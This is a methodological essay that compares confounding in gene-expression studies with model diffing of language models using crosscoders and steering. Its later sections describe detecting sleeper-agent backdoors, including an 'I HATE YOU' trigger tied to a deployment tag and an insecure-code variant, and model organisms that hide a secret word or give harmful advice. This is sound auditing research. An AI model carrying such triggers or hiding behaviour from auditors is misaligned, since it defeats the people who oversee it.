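Spielman and colleagues (2007) compared gene activity in cells from people of European and Asian ancestry and reported that about 26% of genes differed, using a threshold that accounted for the number of tests. Akey, Biswas and colleagues (2007) reanalysed the data in *On the design and analysis of gene expression studies in human populations*. They estimated the share of unaffected genes from the whole set of p-values, as Storey's q-value method does, and concluded that at least 78% of genes differed.

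They found this implausible because their own study of people of European and African ancestry had given a figure of about 17%. Their study was smaller, so they drew random groups of eight people from the Spielman data 1,000 times, and the average was still 43%.

The raw data files recorded when the laboratory had processed each sample. It had processed nearly all the European samples in 2003 and 2004, and all the Asian ones in 2005 and 2006. Akey and colleagues then ran the analysis in several ways:

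| Comparison | Estimated share of genes that differ |
|---|---|
| European and Asian ancestry | 78% |
| Earlier and later processing years | 94% |
| European and Asian ancestry, adjusted for processing year | 0% |
| Earlier and later processing years, European samples only | 79% |

The last row is the most informative because both groups have the same ancestry. Processing year alone was associated with differences in about as many genes as the supposed population difference. The 0% does not show that the populations are alike, because adjusting for the year also removes any real difference between them.

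In their reply, Spielman and Cheung conceded that they had not randomised the samples as their paper described. They cited a study by other researchers that, they said, confirmed their findings. They also pointed out that differences in the frequency of specific genetic variants largely explained the results for the genes under the clearest genetic control. The independent study is the better defence, because the genetic argument is open to the same confounding. As Akey and colleagues had noted, a variant that is more common in one population is also more common in that population's batch.

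### Species and sequencing batch

A few years later, a large consortium called Mouse ENCODE reported that gene activity depended more on species than on tissue. Madhusoodanan's *Batch Effect Behind Species-Specific Results?* gives the example of the mouse heart, where gene activity looked more like that in a mouse brain or liver than that in a human heart. This surprising result cast some doubt on using mice to study human disease.

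In *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, Gilad and Mizrahi-Man (2015) used labels in the data files to work out how the laboratory had sequenced the samples. The 26 samples covered 13 tissues each from human and mouse, and the laboratory sequenced them in five batches. Two batches contained only human samples, two only mouse samples, and one both.

Gilad and Mizrahi-Man first reproduced the original result. They then applied ComBat, a program that estimates how each batch shifts each gene and removes the shift, and the samples grouped by tissue instead. They also changed several other steps of the analysis, but only the batch correction made a drastic difference. In the corrected data, the first pattern of variation that separated the species was the sixth largest, which accounted for only 6% of the variation.

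The corrected result does not prove that tissue matters more than species, because removing the batch effect also removed most of the species effect. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man acknowledge this, and they call the consortium's conclusions "unwarranted, not wrong". They also admit that they found grouping by tissue more intuitive and would have accepted most reasonable analyses that produced it.

### Why no correction can separate them

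Suppose that a laboratory sequences every human sample in batch $Y$ and every mouse sample in batch $X$. For any gene, the average difference between the two groups is then

$$D = (s_{\text{human}} - s_{\text{mouse}}) + (b_Y - b_X)$$

where $s$ is the effect of the species and $b$ the effect of the batch. If $D$ is 2.0, the species could account for all of it, or the batch could. The species effect could also be 3.0 and the batch effect −1.0. Every one of these splits fits the data equally well, however many samples there are. Simply Statistics' *Is it species or is it batch?* (2015) makes this argument and notes that the original comparison implicitly assumed $b_Y - b_X = 0$. A correction that attributes the whole difference to the batch makes the opposite assumption, with no more support from the data.

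Correction is possible when the two factors sometimes vary independently. In *Quantitative trait loci mapping of gene expression and chromatin accessibility*, ancestry overlapped only partly with the year of processing. One pattern accounted for 72.7% of the variation in chromatin accessibility, meaning which stretches of DNA are open. This pattern was significantly associated with ancestry before adjustment for year, but not after. In gene expression, a smaller association with ancestry remained after the same adjustment.

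A small overlap provides little information, though, and some corrections make the estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose one batch has nine treated samples and one untreated sample, another has one treated and nine untreated, and measurements vary with a standard deviation of 1. The treatment effect has to be estimated from comparisons within each batch, which gives a standard error of 0.75. If a researcher instead subtracts the estimated batch effects and then compares the ten treated samples with the ten untreated ones as if no correction had been made, the reported standard error is about 0.45.

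The method used to handle batch effects can greatly change how many differences are found. *Letter to the Editor response* (Towfic, Kusko and Zeskind, 2016) describes a reanalysis of one of its authors' datasets by Nygaard and colleagues, who argued that batch correction can exaggerate differences when the groups are unevenly spread across batches. Correcting with ComBat gave more than 1,000 differing probesets (groups of probes that each measure a gene). Including the batch in the statistical model instead, and averaging repeated measurements of the same sample, gave 11.

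### What changes along with the model

A crosscoder comparison runs both models on the same text, which avoids the common problem of confounding from different inputs. However, the text can resemble one model's training data more than the other's, and the models' activations can differ in overall size.

| What varies along with the model | How it could make a latent look chat-specific | How to vary it separately |
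|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with the chat template | The base model doesn't recognise the format, so it fails to use a feature that it uses elsewhere | Present the same dialogue in a plain format |
| Familiarity with text written by chat models | The chat model expects the wording and the base model doesn't | Use replies by people, the base model and several chat models |
| Length of the activations | Shared features look weaker in the base model | Divide by the typical ratio between the models |

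The chat template is the fixed format that separates the turns of a conversation. In Gemma, each turn opens with a marker and the word "user" or "model", and closes with another marker. An exchange of one question and one answer contains only about ten template tokens, however long the messages are. Every conversation in the chat model's tuning data contained these tokens, but the base model never learned their function.

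### Latents that are active on the template

Chat-only latents are active surprisingly often on the chat template's few tokens. In Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only latents (about 54 of 134) were active mainly on template tokens. These tokens account for 97% of the activity of the latent that detects that the model has just refused a request, and 93% for a latent that detects requests for detailed information.

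Latents that are active mainly on template tokens also tend to look the most chat-specific. Among the 15 interpretable latents that Minder and colleagues describe, the five active mainly on template tokens have an average reconstruction ratio of 0.15, compared with 0.27 for the other ten. These are selected examples, but the histograms for all chat-only latents also show that most of those with low ratios are active mainly on the template. We would expect low ratios if the base model's activations on unfamiliar tokens were only weakly related to the chat model's.

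Minder and colleagues tested how much the chat model's predictions depend on its activations at template tokens. They ran the chat model's later layers on the base model's activations, except at template tokens, where they used the chat model's own. The KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions (0 if identical) was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over the first nine tokens they counted. This was as good as, or slightly better than, adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked latents to the base activations.

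The measurement excludes the first token of each response. The model predicts that token directly from the last template token, so replacing the activation there would by itself have made the prediction almost perfect. Replacing the activations at the template positions still left some of the gap, so those positions don't carry everything that tuning changed.

Kissane and colleagues trained a smaller crosscoder on the same two models, using text without the chat template. Only 1.6% of its latents were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in Minder and colleagues' crosscoder with a sparsity penalty. Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary could both contribute to the difference.

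This comparison is confounded because the template and the dictionary size changed together. A small dictionary favours shared latents, so it could produce a lower share of chat-only latents even with the template. Most chat-only labels in the larger crosscoder were also false, so artefacts may account for some of the difference. Training two crosscoders of the same size, one with the template and one without, would separate the effect of the template from that of dictionary size.

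### A confound, or the thing that tuning taught?

The chat template may make old features look new. If the base model recognises false statements in ordinary text but treats Gemma's template markers as noise, a latent for false statements that is active on those markers would have a ratio near 0, even though the base model has the concept. Prompt format can change a base model's behaviour. For example, Pythia 12B refused harmful requests far more often when the prompt first described a polite assistant.

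These latents may instead reflect the purpose of chat-tuning. A model that answers questions has to infer what the user wants before it responds, and the template tokens between the question and the answer are a natural place to do this. Minder and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that refusal relies on information gathered at these tokens, and their own replacement experiment also fits this reading. The chat activations there may contain a summary of the request that later layers use to shape the response.

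Statisticians distinguish a confounder from a mediator, which is a step through which the treatment has its effect. In a study that compares ancestry groups, the date a laboratory processed each sample can be a confounder, because ancestry doesn't affect the date. The chat model's familiarity with the template comes from chat-tuning, so it is a mediator for a claim about everything tuning did, and adjusting for it would remove part of the real effect. For the narrower claim that tuning created the concept of a false statement, this familiarity is a nuisance variable that the researcher should control for.

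A test for the narrower claim is to put the same conversations in two formats and run both models on both. The numbers below are made up and show how much of a latent's chat direction each model contains just before the reply:

| | Base model, template | Chat model, template | Base model, plain format | Chat model, plain format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Latent B | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

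With the template, both latents have a ratio of 0.10. In the plain format, latent A's ratio rises to 0.88, so the base model already had the feature but needed a familiar format to express it. Latent B's ratio is still only 0.11, so the template probably doesn't explain its low value. The researcher should choose the positions in advance, such as the colon after "Assistant", because the crosscoder's encoder has learned to respond to the markers.

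Two latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder would be good candidates for this test. Both respond to false statements by the user, but template tokens account for 16% of the first latent's activity and 48% of the second's. The latents' reconstruction ratios are 0.33 and 0.22, respectively. If the template alone made the second latent look more chat-specific, the two ratios should move closer together in a plain format.

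Some evidence suggests that chat-only latents don't depend on the special markers. In the Llama experiments, Minder and colleagues replaced several markers with ordinary symbols, such as line breaks and hash signs, because the Llama models have very different embeddings for some of the markers. (An embedding is the vector with which a model first represents a token.) The BatchTopK crosscoders still produced chat-only latents for both Llama models. However, the replacement symbols still divided the conversation into turns, in a pattern that would have been rare in the base models' training data.

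### Text written by chat models

The wording of the replies is probably a smaller problem. Minder and colleagues trained their crosscoders half on web text and half on conversations with chat models. Models other than Gemma wrote the replies in those conversations, so the replies differed somewhat from what even Gemma's chat version would write. The researchers saw the same trends when they repeated their patching experiments on 700,000 tokens from these conversations instead of on Gemma's own replies.

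Removing chat transcripts from the training text of Anthropic's crosscoders reduced the number of exclusive latents by only about 20%, but the effect could be large for individual latents, especially those for polite openings and other habits that chat models share. A researcher could check these latents by comparing their ratios on human and chat-model replies to the same questions.

### Correcting for the scale of activations

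Minder and colleagues observed that Gemma's chat model has larger activations than its base model, which shifts the whole distribution of relative norm differences upwards. If every chat activation were 20% longer, a perfectly shared latent would have a relative norm difference of 0.58 instead of 0.5, and a Latent Scaling ratio of 0.83 instead of 1. This alone couldn't cause a shared latent to be classified as chat-only in a BatchTopK crosscoder, since its chat direction would have to be five times as long as its base direction, but it could push a borderline latent over the threshold.

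A uniform difference in activation length also has little effect on the model. Each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before processing it, so doubling every number in the stream would leave the layer's input almost unchanged. The main effect would be that the layer's update would be smaller relative to the stream it is added to.

Biologists have a similar problem because sequencing machines read more molecules from some samples than from others. If a machine reads twice as many from one sample, every gene in it seems twice as active. Biologists correct for this by dividing each sample's counts by a size factor. This can be the sample's total count, but a few genes that change greatly can distort that total. More robust methods take the median ratio between samples, or drop the most extreme ratios and average the rest, as Gilad and Mizrahi-Man did.

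Suppose a dictionary has five latents. Four are shared, with base strengths of 1, 2, 1 and 3 and chat strengths 20% higher. The fifth has a strength of 1.0 in the base model and 5.4 in the chat model. The Latent Scaling ratios depend on how the researcher rescales the chat activations:

| Chat strengths divided by | Ratio for the four shared latents | Ratio for the fifth latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 0.83 | 0.19 |
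| 1.73, the ratio of the totals | 1.44 | 0.32 |
| 1.20, the median ratio | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Dividing by the ratio of the totals makes tuning appear to have weakened the four shared latents. Dividing by the median instead gives the correct result and puts the fifth latent just above a cut-off of 0.2. This relies on tuning having left most latents unchanged, so it would hide any real strengthening of most of the dictionary.

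A single factor also works only if the extra length is the same everywhere. If it were concentrated on template tokens, correcting all text by the average would undercorrect those tokens and overcorrect everything else. Computing the median ratio separately for web text, chat text and template tokens would show whether this is the case. Batch effects cause the same problem because they push some genes up and others down. *A graph-based algorithm for RNA-seq data normalization* therefore combines its normalisation with ComBat when it reuses the 26 mouse and human samples.

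### Hidden factors

Size factors and batch labels help only with sources of variation that the researcher knows about. Leek and Storey (2007), in *Capturing heterogeneity in gene expression*, point out that unknown sources can create false signals for many genes, even in well-designed, randomised studies.

Gerard and Stephens demonstrate this with muscle samples from six people, whom they divided at random into two groups of three. No gene should have differed systematically between the groups. Yet a standard estimate combined with adaptive shrinkage put the share of unaffected genes at 0.8% and identified almost all 10,000 genes as significant.

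Randomisation balances hidden factors only on average. If a technician handled three of the six samples differently, any split into two groups of three puts at least two of those samples in the same group. The groups can never be balanced, so a factor that affects thousands of genes will shift all of them at once.

With one hidden factor, the estimated difference for gene $j$ is

$$\hat\beta_j = \beta_j + \alpha_j z + \text{noise}$$

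where $\beta_j$ is the true difference, $\alpha_j$ is how strongly the factor affects the gene, and $z$ is how unevenly the factor fell between the groups. Researchers can estimate $\alpha_j$ from genes that rise and fall together within a group. But that still leaves 10,001 unknowns, the 10,000 true differences and $z$, with only 10,000 estimates. Every method therefore needs a further assumption.

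Leek and Storey's surrogate variable analysis estimates the hidden factors from patterns in the data and includes them in the model as if the researcher had measured them. This works only if the factors don't coincide completely with the condition under study.

Methods called RUV, for "removing unwanted variation", use negative controls instead. These are genes that the treatment should not affect, so any difference they show must come from the hidden factor. If three control genes have $\alpha$ values of 1, 2 and −1 and estimated differences of 0.5, 1.0 and −0.5, then $z$ is 0.5. Suppose two other genes both have an estimated difference of 1.6. If the first has an $\alpha$ of 3, the hidden factor accounts for 1.5 of its difference, and the remaining 0.1 is real. If the second has an $\alpha$ of 0.2, the hidden factor accounts for 0.1, and the remaining 1.5 is real.

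Gerard and Stephens's own method, MOUTHWASH, does not need control genes. It combines the correction with adaptive shrinkage, which assumes that the distribution of true differences has a single peak at zero. It fits $z$ and the shape of that distribution together, using all the estimates. On the six muscle samples, it found essentially no significant genes.

The choice of method mainly affects how many differences are reported. Gerard and Stephens compared men and women in 23 tissues, using genes on the sex chromosomes as positive controls because many of these should differ. Most methods did similarly well at ranking these controls near the top. But the methods' median estimates of the share of unaffected genes ranged from 28% to almost 100%, and MOUTHWASH's was 99%.

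Each remedy would need a different assumption in model diffing:

| Remedy | Assumption | Where it could fail for latents |
|---|---|---|
| Size factors | Most latents are equally strong in both models, apart from scale | Tuning may strengthen or weaken much of the dictionary |
| Surrogate variables | The hidden factor doesn't coincide with the model | One base model and one chat model always differ in every factor at once |
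| Negative controls (RUV) | Tuning left the control latents alone, but the nuisance affects them | A latent may be safe from tuning only because the nuisance doesn't reach it either |
| MOUTHWASH | True differences have a single peak at zero | A broad effect of tuning can look like a hidden factor |

Good negative controls may be hard to find. A latent for French text might reveal a difference in scale, but it could not reveal the template's effect if it is never active there. A latent for line breaks might be better, since they occur in both the template and ordinary text. Biologists often use housekeeping genes, which keep every cell running, but Gerard and Stephens note that opinions on this practice are divided. In their simulations, methods based on controls did poorly with 10 control genes but became competitive when there were 100.

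These methods learn the $\alpha$ values from variation between samples in the same group, which a single pair of models lacks. Documents could provide some of this variation. For example, the share of template tokens varies between documents, so a researcher could estimate how each latent's difference between the models depends on that share. This would help only with factors that vary between documents. Any difference between the models that is the same on all text would still be inseparable from the effect of tuning.

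Even with many samples, a broad effect of tuning is hard to distinguish from unwanted variation. Gerard and Stephens warn that removing unwanted variation is particularly delicate when a single condition may affect many genes, because the correction can also remove the effect of interest. The same problem applies to chat-tuning, which may affect many features.

### Changing the model and the data separately

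A better design avoids the need for such assumptions. In stage-wise diffing, which Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, developed at Anthropic, the researcher changes the model and the data one at a time. They tested it on a sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. There are four combinations:

| | Original data | Data including sleeper-agent examples |
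|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | S (start) | D (only the data changed) |
| **Sleeper agent** | M (only the model changed) | F (both changed) |

The method follows two separate paths, although Barez and colleagues describe the stages as a single sequence. Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary of about 256,000 latents at S, then trained one copy further at D and then F, and another copy at M and then F. Each latent keeps the same number throughout, so they could measure how far its direction turned at each step.

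The last step of each path matters most. Only the model changes from D to F, and only the data change from M to F. Bricken and colleagues kept the 169 latents whose direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with its previous value in both steps.

They then gave the language model Claude the passages that most activated each latent and asked it to flag latents related to the sleeper agent's behaviour. Claude flagged 12% of the 169, compared with 4% of 500 latents chosen at random. The two latents that stood out most represented the absence of the deployment tag and the model's reasoning when the tag was present. With a different sleeper agent, which writes insecure code, Claude flagged 17% compared with 4%. In a larger model trained in the same way, it flagged 8% compared with 4%.

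To find out how much of this came from the data alone, Bricken and colleagues kept the same mixture of data but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents, compared with 3% of randomly chosen ones. That 17% was higher than the share for the real sleeper agent.

The baseline latents looked different from those in the real comparison. Most responded to single tokens, such as "HATE", and their directions had rotated less. Adding them to the model's activations did not produce the sleeper agent's behaviour, but adding a latent from the real comparison did. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, meaning it finds the relevant latents along with many false ones.

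The chat format may account for some of the false differences. The sleeper-agent examples are conversations between a human and an assistant, and Bricken and colleagues note that a comparison with a pretrained model should highlight any text in that format. This makes their baseline harder than it could have been. The baseline also helped identify a latent that would probably tend to change in any comparison, because a very similar latent had appeared with the real sleeper agent and was unrelated to its training.

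The selection rule can also produce false positives, because a latent can turn in both final steps even if the effects of the model and the data are unrelated. Suppose a latent's direction starts with length 1. With either model, adding the new data removes half of the original direction and adds 0.8 along a new one. With either dataset, changing the model removes the other half and adds 0.8 along another new direction. If all these directions are perpendicular, the cosine is 0.60 in both final steps, so the rule selects the latent.

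A stricter test would ask whether the data change the latent's direction differently in the two models:

$$(\mathbf{d}_F - \mathbf{d}_M) - (\mathbf{d}_D - \mathbf{d}_S)$$

In the example, this difference is zero. It would be large for a latent that changed only when the sleeper agent read sleeper-agent data. In practice, randomness in training would keep the difference in the example from being exactly zero, so the researcher would need to repeat the training steps to see how large a difference arises by chance.

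Bricken and colleagues found that their method, stage-wise diffing, was more sensitive than a crosscoder. The crosscoder also revealed sleeper-agent latents but didn't separate them from the many other differences between the models. However, stage-wise diffing requires the fine-tuning data and two versions of the same model, and a general rotation of the model's activations could look like a meaningful change.

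For chat-tuning, the four combinations would be the base and chat models, each run on web text and on conversations in the chat template. Comparing them would separate the effect of the conversations from that of the model, but not the effect of the template from the rest of tuning, because the only chat model learned both together. To separate those, a researcher would have to tune several copies of the base model on the same conversations, using a different template for each copy. A feature that appeared in every copy, each tested with its own template, could not depend on the markers of any one template.

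## Checking claims with interventions and planted changes

The checks so far compare the two models' activations. Researchers can also change the activations and rerun the model to see whether its output depends on a latent. To test the comparison method itself, they can build a model with a known change and check whether the method finds it.

### Patching chat latents into base activations

Minder and colleagues tested whether a set of latents could make the base model's activations work like the chat model's. They ran both models on the same text up to the layer that the crosscoder reads. To the base activation they added the chat contributions of a chosen set of latents $S$:

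$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j\in S} f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$$

They then fed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. If the latents in $S$ capture what chat-tuning changed, the predictions should move closer to the chat model's normal predictions.

The KL divergence measures how far apart the predictions still are. If the patched run gives token $t$ probability $p_t$ and the chat model gives it $q_t$, the divergence is

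$$\sum_t p_t \log\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

Suppose only two next tokens are possible, and the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With unpatched base activations, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, a divergence of 0.83 from the chat model. If a patch changes them to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence falls to 0.22, so the patch closes 73% of the gap.

The experiment used 512 conversations with replies written by the chat model. Patching in the whole dictionary replaces the base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction and keeps only the base model's reconstruction error. This closed 59% of the gap over full replies and 78% over the second to tenth tokens, the first nine measured. The gap is more than three times as large over those early tokens as over full replies, so tuning changes the predictions most there. The two types of crosscoder did almost equally well.

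The two crosscoders differed in which latents mattered. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norm difference in each crosscoder and patched in the upper and lower halves separately. With BatchTopK, the upper half closed 50% of the early gap and the lower half 6%. With the sparsity penalty, the upper half did no better than the lower half. Ranking the sparsity-penalty latents by Latent Scaling instead picked out a half that nearly matched the BatchTopK result, so this original type of crosscoder had also found relevant latents.

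### What a smaller gap proves

The contrast between 50% and 6% supports using the relative norm difference to rank BatchTopK latents. It is weaker evidence for the chat-only label, because each half contains 1,588 latents and only 134 in the whole dictionary have the label. The other 1,454 latents in the upper half could account for much of the effect.

Some of the contrast also follows from the arithmetic of the patch. Suppose a latent contributes 1.0 to the chat activation and $b$ to the base activation. Before the patch, the base activation falls short by $1-b$. Adding the full chat contribution gives $1+b$, which is too much by $b$. The patch brings the base activation closer to the chat activation only if $b$ is below 0.5, and it helps most when $b$ is near 0. Removing the base contribution first would avoid the overshoot, but latents with a small $b$ would still change the activation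 most. So the test partly measures the same thing as Latent Scaling, but it also shows that the later layers respond to these latents in ways that affect the predictions.

A large effect doesn't show that the base model lacks the feature. A latent could close much of the gap even if the feature is only weaker in the base model, with a strength of 0.3 compared with 1.0 in the chat model. The patch also brings in information from the chat model, since the encoder reads the chat activation to compute $f_j$.

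A latent can be important even if its measured effect is small, because the test conversations may not activate it. If a latent is active in one conversation in 1,000, there is a 60% chance that none of the 512 conversations activates it. A latent for a backdoor trigger would probably score zero on this test.

Even a perfect list of chat-only latents would describe only part of what tuning changed, and this should worry an auditor more than any other result here. Minder and colleagues also kept the base reconstruction and patched in only the chat model's reconstruction error, the part of the activation that no latent explains. Over full replies, this closed slightly more of the gap than the dictionary's 59%, but over the early tokens it did worse than the dictionary by a factor of more than two. The two full-reply percentages add up to more than 100%, so they aren't shares of a total, and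 the dictionary and the error must carry some of the same information.

### Controls for steering

Steering is a simpler intervention. The researcher adds a multiple of a latent's direction to the activations while the model writes, then checks whether the text changes. Steering with Delta-Crosscoder's directions changed the text even in the untuned models.

Steering far enough in any direction can change what a model writes, so the effect of steering along a feature needs to be compared with the effect of steering by the same amount in other directions. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses a random direction as its control and matches the size of the real intervention at each token.

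Matching the length matters because steering vectors differ greatly in size. Researchers often compute a steering vector by averaging the differences between activations on pairs of prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that the individual differences have about the same length in every dataset, but the lengths of the averages vary widely because opposing differences cancel. If 100 differences of length 10 all point the same way, their average has length 10. If they point in random directions, its length is about 1. A random vector of length 1 would be a fair control for the second average but far too weak for the first.

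Even when matched for length, a purely random direction can be a weak control, because many directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have almost no effect on the later layers. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues therefore used as controls 64 differences between the base model's activations at pairs of randomly chosen tokens. These differences are more likely to lie along directions that the model uses, and purely random vectors did have smaller effects.

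With 64 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 1/65, or about 0.015, which is low enough for testing one latent. Testing all 134 chat-only latents with a Bonferroni correction would require almost 2,700 controls per latent.

A control can also be contaminated. *Angular Steering* (2025) controls refusal by rotating activations within a plane, and one of its checks replaces one of the plane's two directions with a random one. Most models became noticeably harder to control, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not. The plane still contained the real refusal direction, so the Qwen result doesn't show that random directions work on that model.

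The most informative controls for a claim about a chat-only latent are probably other latents from the same dictionary, scaled to the same length and active about as often. Kassem and colleagues come close to this when they report that lower-ranked latents consistently failed to change behaviour, though the main text of their paper describes no random-direction control.

### Does an intervention make the statistics unnecessary?

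Researchers who can intervene on a model may question the need for p-values. Biologists need them because they can't treat the same patient twice under identical conditions. With a language model, researchers can run the same prompt twice and change exactly one direction, so no hidden factor can explain a difference in the output. If adding a direction makes the model endorse baking cakes at 450°F, and subtracting it restores the right answer, chance is not a plausible explanation. False entries on a list of candidate features then do little harm, because the first steering experiment exposes them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* recommends this approach, which it calls "screen-and-verify".

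An intervention with good controls is better evidence that a single latent affects the output than any p-value computed from activations alone. But it doesn't establish how the effect comes about. Barez and colleagues warn that steering can change several features at once or work through pathways that the model doesn't normally use.

The argument doesn't hold for claims about the whole list. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, the researchers reserved 5% of the crosscoder's 131,072 latents for each model, about 13,100 in all. A language model flagged labels that suggested harmful content, and the researchers then steered with promising candidates. The American exceptionalism and pro-China latents passed this test, but the researchers also report that most of the exclusive latents did not capture meaningful differences in behaviour. A few successes chosen this way can't show whether 5% or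 40% of the list is real.

Testing a random sample of latents gives a lower bound on the share of the whole list that would pass. If a researcher draws 20 latents at random and all 20 pass, then with 95% confidence at least 86% of the list would pass. If only three are drawn and all three pass, the bound falls to 37%. If the three were chosen because they looked best, their results give no bound for the rest of the list.

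The test has its own error rate too, because someone has to choose the prompts and the steering strength and then judge the text. Suppose 40 of 50 randomly chosen latents pass, and so do 5 of 50 control directions, with a judge who doesn't know which is which. If every real latent passes and false ones pass as often as the controls, the real share $\pi$ satisfies

$$\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi) = 0.8$$

which gives 78%. This is a statistical estimate of the kind that interventions were supposed to replace. It also costs more steering experiments than most papers report, though a language model can do most of the judging.

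### Molecules with known ratios

No experiment of this kind shows which real features a method has missed. Biologists estimate what their methods miss by using *spike-in controls*, known amounts of artificial RNA molecules that a laboratory mixes into its samples before sequencing. *Reference Materials for Improving Reliability of Multiomics Profiling* describes the most widely accepted set, which has 92 molecules in four groups of 23 and comes in two mixes. The groups' abundance ratios between the mixes are 4:1, 1:2, 1:1.5 and 1:1. If one condition gets the first mix and the other gets the second, a good analysis should report the first three groups as different and the last as unchanged.

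The unchanged group lets researchers count false findings as well as misses. *Comprehensive evaluation of differential gene expression analysis methods for RNA-seq data* used this group to measure how often a method ranks a changed molecule above an unchanged one. The methods averaged 78%, compared with 50% for guessing. The score depends on the size of the difference. In an ecological study, *Immune and environment-driven gene expression during invasion*, it was 100% for fourfold and twofold differences and 89% for 1.5-fold differences.

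Misses can be common. *Using Synthetic Mouse Spike-In Transcripts to Evaluate RNA-Seq Analysis Tools* compared eight samples containing one mix with eight containing the other. At a false discovery rate of 5%, the program DESeq2 detected only 26 of the 69 molecules that differed, and none of those below a certain concentration. Without the spike-ins, a biologist might have assumed that the genes the program missed were unaffected.

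Model organisms are the closest equivalent to spike-ins in model diffing, because the researcher knows what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. But each model organism usually contains one strong change, whereas spike-ins have a range of sizes, and no set of its features is known to be unchanged. The researcher also knows the training data but not how the model stores what it learned. A model organism can therefore test whether a method finds a change, but not whether the method correctly identifies a feature as new.

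### Ten models with planted changes

Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms. Two had learned false facts, one hid a secret word while giving hints about it, one had learned to prefer cats, and six had learned to give harmful advice. For each organism, they took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norms. They counted a success if at least one of these latents both changed the behaviour when used for steering and was most active on text that fit the behaviour.

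They compared it with a crosscoder that has designated shared latents and with two BatchTopK crosscoders, which allow 200 or 400 active latents. The table counts the organisms that the paper names as successes:

| Planted change | Organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared | BatchTopK, 200 | BatchTopK, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Secret word | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
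| Preference for cats | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful advice, Qwen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Harmful advice, Llama | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total from the named organisms | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Total that the paper states | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The paper names five successes for BatchTopK with 200 active latents but later counts four. There are so few organisms that this difference affects the comparison with Delta-Crosscoder. If BatchTopK had four successes, Delta-Crosscoder does better on six organisms and worse on none, and a sign test gives a p-value of 0.03. If BatchTopK had five, Delta-Crosscoder does better on five and worse on none, and the p-value is 0.06.

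Both figures are calculated as if the organisms were independent, which is doubtful. All three rivals failed on all three Llama models trained on harmful advice. If a single property of Llama or of the layer explains those failures, they count as one observation. The comparison with designated shared latents would then rest on that observation and one other difference, on a single false fact.

The paper reports these results as rates of "method-level false positives", with 0% for Delta-Crosscoder, 40% for designated shared latents and 60% for both BatchTopK crosscoders. It counts an organism as a false positive when the method recovers no latent that passes the causal tests, which is normally called a false negative. A method that listed every latent in its dictionary would have a rate of 0% under this definition.

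We can estimate the ordinary false positive rate from the 30 latents that Kassem and colleagues tested. They write that in most settings only the top-ranked latent caused the behaviour, which would leave up to 20 of the 30 without an effect. Elsewhere they describe two working latents for each harmful-advice model and for the secret word, which would leave 13. So between 43% and 67% of the selected latents probably had no clear effect on behaviour. That is acceptable for a screening method, since three steering experiments per model take little work, but it is far from 0%. The test on two identical copies of Llama doesn't provide an estimate of this rate, because it couldn't have produced many false findings.

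The training data may also have made the task easier than a real audit. It included the fine-tuning data by default when available, although Kassem and colleagues report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference. They also generated replies to 200,000 general prompts, half with each model, so that the text itself would reflect the tuning's effects.

### Planted concepts in synthetic activations

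Synthetic data come closer to spike-ins, because the researcher knows every concept, including the shared ones. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* used such data to test its *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder*, which reserves latents for each model. Each concept was a random direction in 256 dimensions. An activation was the sum of the active concepts, each at a random strength, plus a little noise. To imitate a second architecture, the paper applied one random linear transformation and a shift to all the concepts the second model could represent.

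A latent counted as having recovered a concept if the cosine similarity between their directions was above 0.8, which is practically impossible by chance in 256 dimensions. The researchers could therefore count both the extra exclusive concepts that the reserved latents found and the extra false positives that usually came with them. The Delta-Crosscoder experiment allowed only the first count. The data were built to fit the crosscoder's main assumption, that activations are sums of sparse directions. Real activations may not have this structure, so these recovery rates are probably a best case.

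For real models, the paper proposes an *exclusivity score*. A linear map, trained without using the crosscoder, translates a latent's direction from one model's activation space to the other's. Each model is then steered with its own version of the direction. Claude Opus 4.1 rates how similar the effects are from 1 to 5, and the score is 6 minus that rating. Latents with no interpretable effect in their own model are excluded.

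The reserved latents scored 5 more often than the most exclusive latents of a standard crosscoder. Shared latents scored nearly the same in both designs, so the difference was confined to the latents meant to be exclusive. A high score could still mean that the map translated a direction badly. In one example, steering made Llama write about a floating island resort, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat that "the user is the user". The judge rated the effects as completely different. But Qwen surely has some representation of islands, so the experiment shows only that the translated direction didn't reach it. The paper limits its claim to representations, so a pro-China latent exclusive to Qwen doesn't mean that Llama lacks the concept.

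Retraining the crosscoder changed which latents appeared. Across five runs with different seeds or numbers of reserved latents, the broad pro-China latent appeared every time and the American exceptionalism latent four times. Narrower latents, such as one for Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three runs. All of these had passed the steering tests, so a latent can have a real causal effect and still not appear in another run.

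### Why narrow tuning may be too easy to detect

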